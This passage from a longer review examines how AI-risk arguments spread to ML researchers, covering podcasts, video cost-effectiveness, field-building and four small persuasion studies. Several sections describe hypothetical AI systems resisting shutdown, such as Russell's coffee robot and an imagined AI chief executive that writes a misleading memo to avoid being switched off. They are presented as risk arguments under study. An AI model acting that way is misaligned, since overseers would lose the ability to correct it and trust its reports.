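Michael Trazzi, who makes podcasts and TikTok clips about AI risk, says that people watch about 40 per cent of a good 12-minute video but only 12 per cent of his most popular podcasts. For a two-hour interview, that would still be about 14 minutes, roughly three times as long as they spend on the short video. An interviewer who knows the field can also press a guest on weak steps in an argument, which matters to listeners trained to look for them.

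Books have room for the whole argument, but a reader can follow it and then carry on as before, as Bengio did after *Human Compatible*. Films depend more on emotion. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary from producers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, includes interviews with the heads of AI companies. One of its producers, Ted Tremper, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that his father leaned forward, said "Wow" and "fully got it". In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, Shapira worried that many people agree after such a discussion but the feeling then dissipates.

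People who watch a film or listen to a long podcast on AI risk have usually already decided that the subject deserves their time. Sceptical researchers are more likely to come across a headline or a colleague's post, which have little room for the argument. The most detailed formats therefore tend not to reach the people with the most objections.

### Where people say they first heard the arguments

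Nobody appears to have published a survey of where ML researchers first encountered the arguments about AI risk, let alone one that separates podcasts from other media. In its surveys, AI Impacts asks only how much researchers have thought about the subject.

Programmes that train people for AI safety survey their applicants, and *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field Building Insights* reviews some of this material. A commenter on the review with access to data from the Alignment Jams, a series of research events, mentioned a 70-person survey of attitudes to AI risk arguments ("basically, 'what converted you'") and offered to share results privately. That survey is the most relevant, but 70 people who took part in safety events are a poor guide to the thousands who publish at NeurIPS.

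Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, keeps better records and has led many people into AI safety. When members said where they had first heard of the movement, about 18 per cent named a personal contact and 16 per cent named 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with its own podcast. In one survey round, the writer Sam Harris's show accounted for more than 60 per cent of podcast mentions. A single popular programme can therefore bring in a noticeable group of people, though personal contacts can matter more. However, these figures don't show how people first heard about AI risk, and most members of the movement are not ML researchers.

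Even a good survey of this kind would rely on memory, and people may recall a striking video but forget the friend who sent it to them. Surveys of people who joined the field also leave out those who watched the same video and did not join.

### What a dollar of video buys

Without data on persuasion, some funders count attention. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared video channels using a unit they call the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

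Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures the audience. It is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for viewers with more influence, talent or money. Qf measures how well the message comes across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. Qm measures how closely the message matches the evaluator's values, on a scale from −1 to 1. Dividing the total by the cost gives a score per dollar.

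For Miles's channel, they estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes and a cost of $1 million, based on ten years at $100,000 a year. They gave his audience a weight of 12, and his combined quality weight was also 12. Multiplying the minutes by the combined weight and dividing by the cost gives about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Good channels generally scored between 150 and 300. Without the quality weights, Miles's score is about 32 minutes per dollar, compared with 8 for a Super Bowl advertisement.

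Miles then disputed the inputs. His channel's records showed 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his videos with the channel Computerphile. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants, a figure he got by asking an AI research tool. With his numbers, the score rises to roughly 5,700 per dollar, fifteen times the original. Part of the difference comes from the $1 million, which seems to have included a value for his unpaid time. Because the estimate changed so much when Miles checked it, it is not much use for choosing between channels.

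The ranking also depends on the unit. A commenter who counted views instead of minutes ranked Trazzi's TikTok clips first, at 217 views per dollar, six times the next channel's figure. Abramovitch and Chen's formula gives the hundredth minute somebody watches the same weight as the first, although a newcomer probably learns more from the first.

The audience weight matters most for the spread of ideas among researchers, and it is largely guesswork. Abramovitch raised Miles's weight after asking about 50 people, nearly all of them at two social gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety video makers they watched. All named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is some evidence that videos draw people into the field, but he collected it where people already in the field tend to gather. Nobody has counted how many viewers publish ML papers. An 80,000 Hours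 video about the forecast scenario *AI 2027* drew almost nine million views, but good data is also lacking on who watched it and what they did afterwards.

### Hinton and Bengio explain themselves

The two most prominent converts do not credit popular media with changing their minds. When Hinton left Google, he told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. He explained the technical reason to MIT Technology Review. Large language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, so Hinton inferred that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Many copies of a digital model can also pool what each has learned, which brains cannot do.

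In those interviews, Hinton mainly credited capable models and his own thinking about hardware for changing his estimate of how soon loss of control would matter. He already knew the argument about loss of control, which he had discussed with Bostrom in 2015.

Hinton has since become one of the main people through whom others encounter AI safety ideas. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He had also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. A researcher who sees only the 10 per cent figure may think Hinton is more confident than he is.

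Bengio gives arguments a larger part, though a late one. In his 2023 essay, he describes reading closely about AI safety after the new models appeared. For years before that, his belief that advanced AI was far off and his attachment to his life's work had held him back. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025, he gave another reason, which was that he had begun to wonder whether his young grandson would still have a life in 20 years.

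The two men have known each other for decades and went public within months of each other, so it is hard to rule out influence from colleagues, even where neither emphasises it.

### Ng and LeCun reply

Ng had made the comparison with overpopulation on Mars, but his 2023 letter was milder. He accepted that AI brings bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentrated power, but he thought its overall effect was hugely positive and could not see how it would lead to extinction. He was persuaded by Andreessen's history of moral panics, which included predictions that elevators would cause brain fever and that novels would corrupt the young. He also remembered that Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned about AI roughly a decade earlier.

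Ng noticed that this time, unlike in those panics, prominent scientists shared the alarm. Out of respect for them, he promised to keep an open mind and to interview people who took the risk seriously. He soon published a conversation with Hinton in which they agreed that AI models understand the world to some degree, and that researchers should try to reach a consensus on the risks. Still unconvinced that December, he complained in a statement to a US Senate forum that the arguments that AI could cause human extinction were vague and amounted to "it could happen".

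Somebody who wants to slow down a useful technology should explain how it would cause harm. Hinton has begun to do this, telling the BBC that AI could design viruses, carry out cyberattacks and cause chaos "just by talking to people". Ng could fairly answer that a list of possible weapons does not show that a machine would use them, or how likely it would be to succeed.

LeCun's best-known reply is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador while LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their view, humans have that urge because they evolved as social animals that had to survive and compete, while a machine has no such history and will seek power only if someone builds it to.

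Stuart Russell answered that a machine needs no survival instinct to have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since a robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is off. LeCun replied that designers would not give a robot a single goal without safeguards. He has also compared AI safety to the engineering of jet engines, which people made reliable by building and improving them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether engineers can find and correct mistakes while the systems are still weak enough to correct. Jet engines failed many times as they were improved, and those who fear AI doubt that people could recover from as many failures with a machine more capable than its makers.

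LeCun also dismisses the probabilities people quote as gut feelings, according to IBTimes Australia. Hinton agrees that they are gut feelings, but the two differ over whether a guess of 10 per cent from well-informed people is a reason for caution.

### The Palisade interviews

For years, most researchers who gave long interviews about extinction were famous, retired or already known as safety campaigners. In September 2026, Palisade Research published a series of filmed interviews with less famous staff from AI companies. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, describes the series as an attempt to reach the public outside the echo chamber of social media. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the leading companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Rosie Campbell, who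 left OpenAI in 2024, recalled that it was becoming more compartmentalised and harder to influence from within. Participants also said their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

These interviews are useful evidence about the places where the speakers worked and about what some employees will now say under their own names. They show very little about how common such views are, because the sample is unrepresentative, as Palisade acknowledges. SMARTmania adds that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that Palisade had so far published only 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. The only participant from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company and is Palisade's director.

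Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Ladish left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both are afraid, so readers can infer little about a person's beliefs from whether that person stays at a company.

### Are the warnings marketing?

A researcher who hears an AI company warn that its product could end the world may reasonably suspect that the warning is advertising. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* observes that a product powerful enough to destroy the world sounds like a very good product. A piece in Undark made a similar charge, asking why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with present harms.

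Two accounts suggest that the fear is not mainly for show, because people in the AI industry also express it in private. In the posts that accompanied his resignation, quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt and that executives express more fear among themselves than they do in the press. The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time at Silicon Valley parties and conferences and interviewed AI researchers off the record. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, some of them think there is a chance that their technology will kill everyone. Neither account is easy to check, since one comes from a former insider with a cause and the other relies on unnamed sources.

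AI Impacts' surveys are a more general test, because participants answer in confidence and many work at universities with no product to sell. Still, about half of the participants in 2024 put the danger at 10 per cent or more. A publicity campaign could have influenced the university researchers, but they have no commercial reason to repeat its claims.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic also plans to warn investors in its public share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning that could deter buyers is some evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because lawyers list even remote dangers in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.

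*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that some people called Coxon's resignation post a marketing ploy and others questioned his experience. The political scientist Ian Bremmer said he was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion after six weeks in the job, although Coxon said he had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The people issuing the warnings mostly seem to mean them, but AI companies may still benefit from some of them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of Palisade's speakers, tells viewers to distrust her because a laboratory pays her. The same caution applies to sceptics, since LeCun spent years at a company that wanted to release its models freely, and Ng invests in AI start-ups. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions whether talk of extinction attracted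 investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush made people more worried.

### Robots on the cover

Popular coverage of AI risk often borrows from science fiction, and many researchers hold this against the subject. Even a sympathetic article in Punto Informatico compares a description of godlike superintelligence by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, to the plot of a B-movie, before admitting that the rest of what he says is not funny. The Jerusalem Post ran a picture with its report on the Palisade interviews whose caption said that the real danger "isn't a robot apocalypse" and lies in biased data, so a hurried reader could easily have come away with the opposite of what the researchers said.

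The clichés annoy specialists, and they can also mislead researchers about the argument for loss of control. That argument requires only a capable system whose goals differ slightly from the ones its makers intended, but films present a human-like villain with a grudge. Researchers who know the danger from *The Terminator* may think they have refuted the argument by pointing out that software has no hatred. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that human-like framing makes speculative minds intuitively vivid, but adds that its effect on people's fears needs further study.

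People who use such images can rightly reply that a danger can be real even if someone has made a film about it, and that stories attract viewers who would not open a technical paper. But for a technical audience, familiarity may be a smaller problem than looking silly, because a researcher who thinks a topic looks silly has a professional reason to avoid it, whatever its merits. No one seems to have run the easy experiment of showing ML researchers the same argument with and without a robot on the cover to find out how much harm the pictures do.

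### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

The objection that AI doomsaying is a distraction has had more influence. Bender, as Ng quotes her, says it distracts from discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. The Atlantic article that Ng cites called such warnings "a decoy". Ng also argued that regulators who spend time on autonomous nuclear weapons have less time for privacy law.

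*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks this objection into steps. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distracts people from present harms. The paper finds it doubtful that the talk caused the investment, and also that the investment drew attention away. It considers similar arguments about the prominence of technology executives, and concedes that executives who resist regulation while praising self-regulation could well distract from current harms. But it notes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

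In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of the objection in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. If attention to one danger reduces concern about another, the first group should have worried less about present harms.

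The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not lower their concern about bias, misinformation or jobs. Every group still worried more about present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as concluding that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. She was hardly promoting the distant risks. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* complains that she called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

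The experiments varied only what people read, so they can support a causal claim, unlike most evidence on media and AI risk. But they tested members of the public and measured reactions to headlines. ML researchers might respond differently to a sustained argument, and months of coverage might have effects that a few headlines don't.

Time and money are also limited in a way that worry is not. A doctoral student who writes a thesis on deceptive AI does not write one on biased hiring software, and a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between such topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented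 harms less visible. Settling that dispute would require tracking budgets and research topics over several years.

### Funding and training as a rival explanation

Organisations with money may have done more than media to spread AI safety ideas, as Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe a community, rooted in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, that sustains itself by producing knowledge and recruiting people at the same time. Its web forums and careers advice bring in newcomers, while forecasting, research and prize competitions give them work that other members recognise. Members then take its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. On this account, a concern that an ML researcher hears from a colleague may trace back to a grant that paid for the colleague's training.

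MATS is a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68 per cent of responding alumni had published work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) during or after the programme. For 78 per cent, their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety ideas have long circulated, so part of this work reached people who already took the subject seriously.

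*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a later survey, from 2025, of 123 alumni. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that their views of what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect. People who win a competitive fellowship might have found another way into the field. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be far more informative.

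Field-building explains the growth of safety research better than it explains opinion in the wider field. A fellowship can turn an interested graduate into a safety researcher within months, which a podcast cannot do by itself. But applicants must already have heard of the subject, and most of the thousands of conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts have had no contact with such a programme. Field-building also does little to explain why Hinton changed his mind, which he says was because of the models.

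Funders also pay for much of the media. Abramovitch and Chen put the foundation Open Philanthropy's grants to the YouTube channel Rational Animations at about $2.8 million, and the channel later said it had spent $4.4 million in total. Mox, a San Francisco venue where Abramovitch questioned some of his 50 respondents, has since announced a paid three-month programme for twenty video makers. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* justifies the expense with an estimate of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. When a student sees one of those videos, applies for a fellowship and later persuades a colleague, the money, the video and the conversation have all contributed, but a survey that allows one answer will record only one of them.

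## What happens when researchers are shown the arguments

Podcasts, colleagues and training programmes can spread concern about AI risk only if the arguments persuade some of the researchers who hear them. Four small studies since 2022 have examined how audiences react to the arguments. About half of the researchers who spent up to an hour discussing the arguments said months later that the conversation had affected their beliefs, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their beliefs anyway. The only study to assign readings at random found that a few minutes of reading made no clear difference.

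### An hour with an interviewer

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. The emailed invitation offered payment and asked for views on the benefits and risks of AI, without mentioning AI safety. Usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference authors accepted, and Gates thinks the sample leaned towards sociable people who had time to spare and wanted to help or earn money. Nearly 40 per cent were PhD students, and 87 of the 97 were men.

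The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked whether and when AI would be able to do every human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's, and then presented two arguments about an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, its owners ask it to maximise profit without exploiting people. Nobody knows how to turn these wishes into a mathematical goal, so a very capable system may pursue something its designers didn't intend, which is known as the alignment problem. In the second argument, the same system notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. If it needs human approval, it could write a memo that leaves out awkward facts. Russell made the same point about shutdown to LeCun with his example of the robot sent for coffee.

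Among the interviewees, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point. Of the 91 who responded to the argument about shutdown, 55 called that one valid at some point. These figures overstate how convinced the researchers were, because Gates's team counted anyone who ever said "valid" as agreeing. At some point 58 people also called the alignment argument invalid, so at least 18 of them said both within the hour.

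Some who rejected the alignment argument expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development or catch it in testing. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too. The usual replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would give a system such a goal, and that humans or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen interviewees volunteered that they worried more about people misusing AI.

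Gates asked 58 of the 97 interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41 per cent) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind, and made it a standard question only in the later interviews. If none of the other 39 changed their mind, the share of all interviewees who did was about a quarter. The change could also be about something other than danger, such as whether AI of this kind would ever arrive. Thirty people said at some point that it never would, and nine of them also estimated when it would.

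At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to do something new in their work. This is the best available evidence that a conversation about AI risk can affect ML researchers for months.

The nature of the effect is less clear, because Gates asked only for a yes or no, not which way people's beliefs had moved. Of those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of everyone else who replied. Some of the doubters may have been persuaded later, while others may simply have enjoyed the discussion or thought of better objections afterwards.

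None of the 13 people who said during the interviews that they might be interested in alignment research later reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had either said no to such research or given no answer about it. With numbers this small the pattern may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat polite interest as a sign of future work. A "new action" could also be anything from reading a paper to changing a thesis topic.

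Events between the interview and the email could also have changed people's views. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made striking images from written descriptions, and Google announced PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes. A researcher whose views shifted that spring might credit the interview even if the new models had influenced them more. Separating the two influences would have required a similar group of researchers whom Gates did not interview.

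### The texts researchers prefer

Most people who want to persuade researchers cannot interview each one, so they send them something to read. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) describes a pilot study that Gates ran with Collin Burns to find out which introductions to AI safety researchers respond to best. They selected authors at random from three leading ML conferences, and about 28 took part. Each participant read or watched the same eight items and rated them from 1 to 7 on how much they liked the content, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table ranks the items, with an equals sign marking ties.

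| Item | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on the 2022 interviews | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments about Alignment* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
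| Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment* | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman are ML researchers writing for their own field. Cotra and Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, and Carlsmith is a philosopher. Gates notes that people in effective altruism like the items by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, so the introductions safety advocates would naturally send a colleague may be the wrong ones. In their comments, participants often asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

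A reader who commented on the post by Gates objected that the ratings might not measure persuasion. Participants rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each item, not whether it made them take AI risk more seriously, so an article on another subject could have won. The winner, Steinhardt's series, comes close to being such an article, since it is mainly about how AI systems change qualitatively as they get larger and says little about risk. A researcher could enjoy the series and agree with it without changing their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

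Another commenter, responding to *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on a different forum, noticed that the unpopular pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith are also the most direct about existential risk. Participants may have disliked these pieces for their philosophical style or for their conclusion. They may also have given more credit to authors they respected, which Gates and Burns did not test by printing the same essay under different names.

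All the participants went through the items in the same order, so each rating may depend on what came before it. They also rated Gates's own talk knowing that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. Gates doubts that this mattered much, because people criticised the talk freely in their comments.

The results are still useful for choosing what to send a colleague, if the aim is to have it read. A gentle introduction might start a researcher thinking about the subject and make them more open to a stronger argument six months later. But someone who chooses texts only by how much researchers like them may end up sending ones that omit the disputed claim.

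### Five minutes with a randomly chosen text

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to measuring persuasion. Severin Field, then a research fellow in Cambridge, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and about 10 per cent replied. The 111 participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again.

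A computer assigned each participant one of four readings. One was an extract from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which also appeared in the pilot. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a third from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a WIRED article about blocking the malicious use of AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. If the arguments are persuasive, participants who read them should have changed their views more than those who read the WIRED article.

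Before reading the extracts, 77 per cent of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Afterwards, participants' answers shifted slightly towards more concern, though the shift was too small to rule out chance. They reacted in much the same way to Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario as to the WIRED article, and found Russell's extract the most convincing.

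Field may be right to suggest that people hold settled views of AI and find them hard to change, but the study was too small to show this. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, which followed the reading, or about 22 for each text. Participants' answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.19 points on the five-point scale. With that much spread and groups of 22, the final answers of two groups would have to differ by about a whole point for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Taking account of each person's earlier answers would help, but a shift of a quarter of a point would probably still go undetected.

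The reading was also very short. According to the consent form, it would take less than five minutes, which is barely enough time to state the argument for loss of control, let alone address a specialist's objections. One participant complained that the reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another wrote that nobody with a scientific brain would extrapolate from a trend in this way, since by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length known to physics. The pilot participants had also asked for evidence and less drama.

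### Does ignorance explain the sceptics?

Field also asked participants how well they knew some AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. "Scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, was unfamiliar to 58 per cent.

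People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried about the risks. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of those unfamiliar with it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was negatively correlated (−0.23) with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it, and recommends that safety advocates start by teaching the concepts.

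With a correlation of −0.23, familiarity is associated with only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (−0.23 squared is about 0.05). Even if familiarity caused all of that 5 per cent, teaching everyone the term would leave most of the disagreement in place.

There are also good reasons to doubt that learning the vocabulary of AI safety causes researchers to worry about AI. Researchers who already worry are more likely to read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. Friends or an employer may introduce someone to both the vocabulary and the worry at the same time.

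A few safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship in Cambridge, could have produced most of the correlation. They made up 9.3 per cent of those who gave their occupation, or about eight people if 86 participants answered that question, as the published percentages suggest. On average they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, while academics gave it 3.27. If these eight scored 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale of 0 to 4, and everybody else averaged 1.1 with no connection among them between familiarity and worry, a realistic spread of answers would still give a correlation of about −0.21 across the whole sample. These familiarity scores are invented but plausible, and anyone with the data could test this explanation by leaving the safety researchers out.

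Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Most participants did not know "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Teaching these people the vocabulary might only raise their scores on the familiarity questions.

The best test of Field's recommendation would be to teach the concepts to randomly chosen researchers and see whether they become more worried than the rest. Field's readings came closest to this and had no clear effect. A proper lesson might have more effect than a five-minute extract, but the correlation gives little reason to expect it.

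### An evening at Harvard

An audience at Harvard did change its views, though few in it were ML researchers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public talk based on the book. He spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised common objections, such as that language models may be better at understanding what people want because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

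In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both questionnaires with answers that could be matched. Only eight of them were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. Most of the rest worked outside universities or had retired.

The main question was AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies continued largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

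People who were new to the arguments changed their answers the most. Of the 15 who said they had heard only a little about the arguments before, 60 per cent gave a higher range afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 per cent gave a higher range. None of the ten who described themselves as experts gave a higher range, and two gave a lower one.

None of the ten experts moved up, but ten people are too few to show that the arguments work on beginners and fail with experts. If each expert had the same 22 per cent chance of moving up as people in the next most knowledgeable group, there would still be about a one in twelve chance that none of them did. The experts also rated their own expertise, and they rated it in the arguments about existential risk. Some may have learned those arguments through campaigning or long reading and never trained a model.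 They had probably heard Soares's arguments before, so the evening gave them little reason to change their minds.

Attendees reported their prior familiarity only after the event. Those who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, which would make newcomers appear more persuadable than they were. Asking everyone on arrival would have avoided this.

Before the event, people who had read a lot about the arguments gave estimates similar to those of people who had read little. This is evidence against a general rule that familiarity raises concern, though everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. After an hour of discussion, the less familiar people tended to give higher estimates than the more familiar ones. Their estimates may therefore fall as they learn more, but Kestin and Soares did not contact the audience again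 to check.

The same people produced the event and measured its effect. The questionnaires were anonymous, but respondents had just listened to an author argue that AI would kill them and could easily guess which answer he hoped for. The survey report acknowledges this pressure, and it also treats respondents' greater confidence in their answers as a sign that they had truly updated their beliefs. But people persuaded by a skilled speaker would feel more confident whether or not he was right.

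### How the designs compare

| | Interviews, 2022 | Reading pilot, 2022 | Random readings, 2025 | Harvard event, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 40 to 60 minutes, one to one | Eight items, some of them long talks | Under 5 minutes of reading | About an hour in an audience |
| People behind the main result | 82 of 97 | About 28 | 87 of 111 | 89 of about 180 |
| ML researchers among them | Nearly all | All | Most | Few at most |
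| What they reported | A lasting effect, yes or no | Liking, agreement, information | Agreement with nine statements | Probability of catastrophe |
| Pressure to please | Strong | Some | Weak | Some |
| Comparison group | None | None | Readers of a WIRED article | None |
| Later follow-up | After 5 to 6 months | None | None | None |

The studies differ in almost everything besides length of contact, so their results don't establish that an hour persuades people and five minutes does not. For example, a researcher can truthfully report a "lasting effect" without any change in their score on Field's scale, and the Harvard audience might have shown no change if Kestin and Soares had asked only whether technical researchers should be concerned.

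The participants also differ. Gates's invitation, like that of AI Impacts, gave worried researchers no special reason to accept, whereas the Harvard audience knew what it was coming to hear. Sceptics can also drop out once they see the questions. Dietterich, who criticised AI Impacts' survey, was invited to take it but declined after reading it through, according to Scientific American. Sceptics who leave before reaching a persuasive text are not counted as unpersuaded, and 24 of Field's 111 participants dropped out before the final part.

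Pressure to please was probably strongest in the interviews. The interviewees had talked with Gates for up to an hour and been paid, and Gates then emailed them personally to ask whether the conversation had made a difference. Some will have said yes out of kindness. Field's participants filled in an online form that collected no personal information, so they had nobody to disappoint. Field's study therefore had the least pressure to please, but it also had the shortest contact with participants, and either could explain why their views changed so little.

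Only Field's study, which assigned readings at random, can show that a text caused a change, but it was too small to show much. The interviews can show that many researchers believe a conversation affected them. The Harvard audience gave higher numbers immediately after the event, and the event is the obvious explanation because so little time had passed. It is unclear how much of that rise was persuasion and how much was politeness.

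### What a conversation can do that a passage can't

There is still good reason to expect a long conversation to do more than a short text, because researchers reject the arguments at different points. One of Gates's interviewees might have thought that human-level AI would never exist, another that engineers would fix any fault in testing, and another that misuse by people was the bigger problem. A writer has to guess which objection a reader will have, but an interviewer can ask and spend the time on that one.

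Some objections also have to be answered before others. It is pointless to argue about whether an AI chief executive would resist being switched off with someone who thinks no machine will ever do the job. Gates's interviewees who expected such machines were more likely to accept the arguments. A conversation can first cover whether such machines will exist and then whether they would be dangerous, but a five-minute passage has room to argue only one of these points, so the other has to be assumed.

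Researchers also have to defend their opinions in conversation, and may find that a reply such as "we would just turn it off" needs more support than they expected. Someone reading the arguments, by contrast, can assume the author has overlooked something and move on. Interviewers may also find that they have no good answer to a researcher's technical question.

However, more discussion does not always reduce disagreement. In another project, 22 generalist forecasters and subject specialists who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group substantially changed its view. The participants already had well-developed opinions, and few of the sceptics were specialists in AI, but they had far more opportunity to answer each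 other's objections than Gates's interviewees did. Conversation may be most persuasive to people who haven't yet thought much about the question, which would also fit the newcomers at Harvard.

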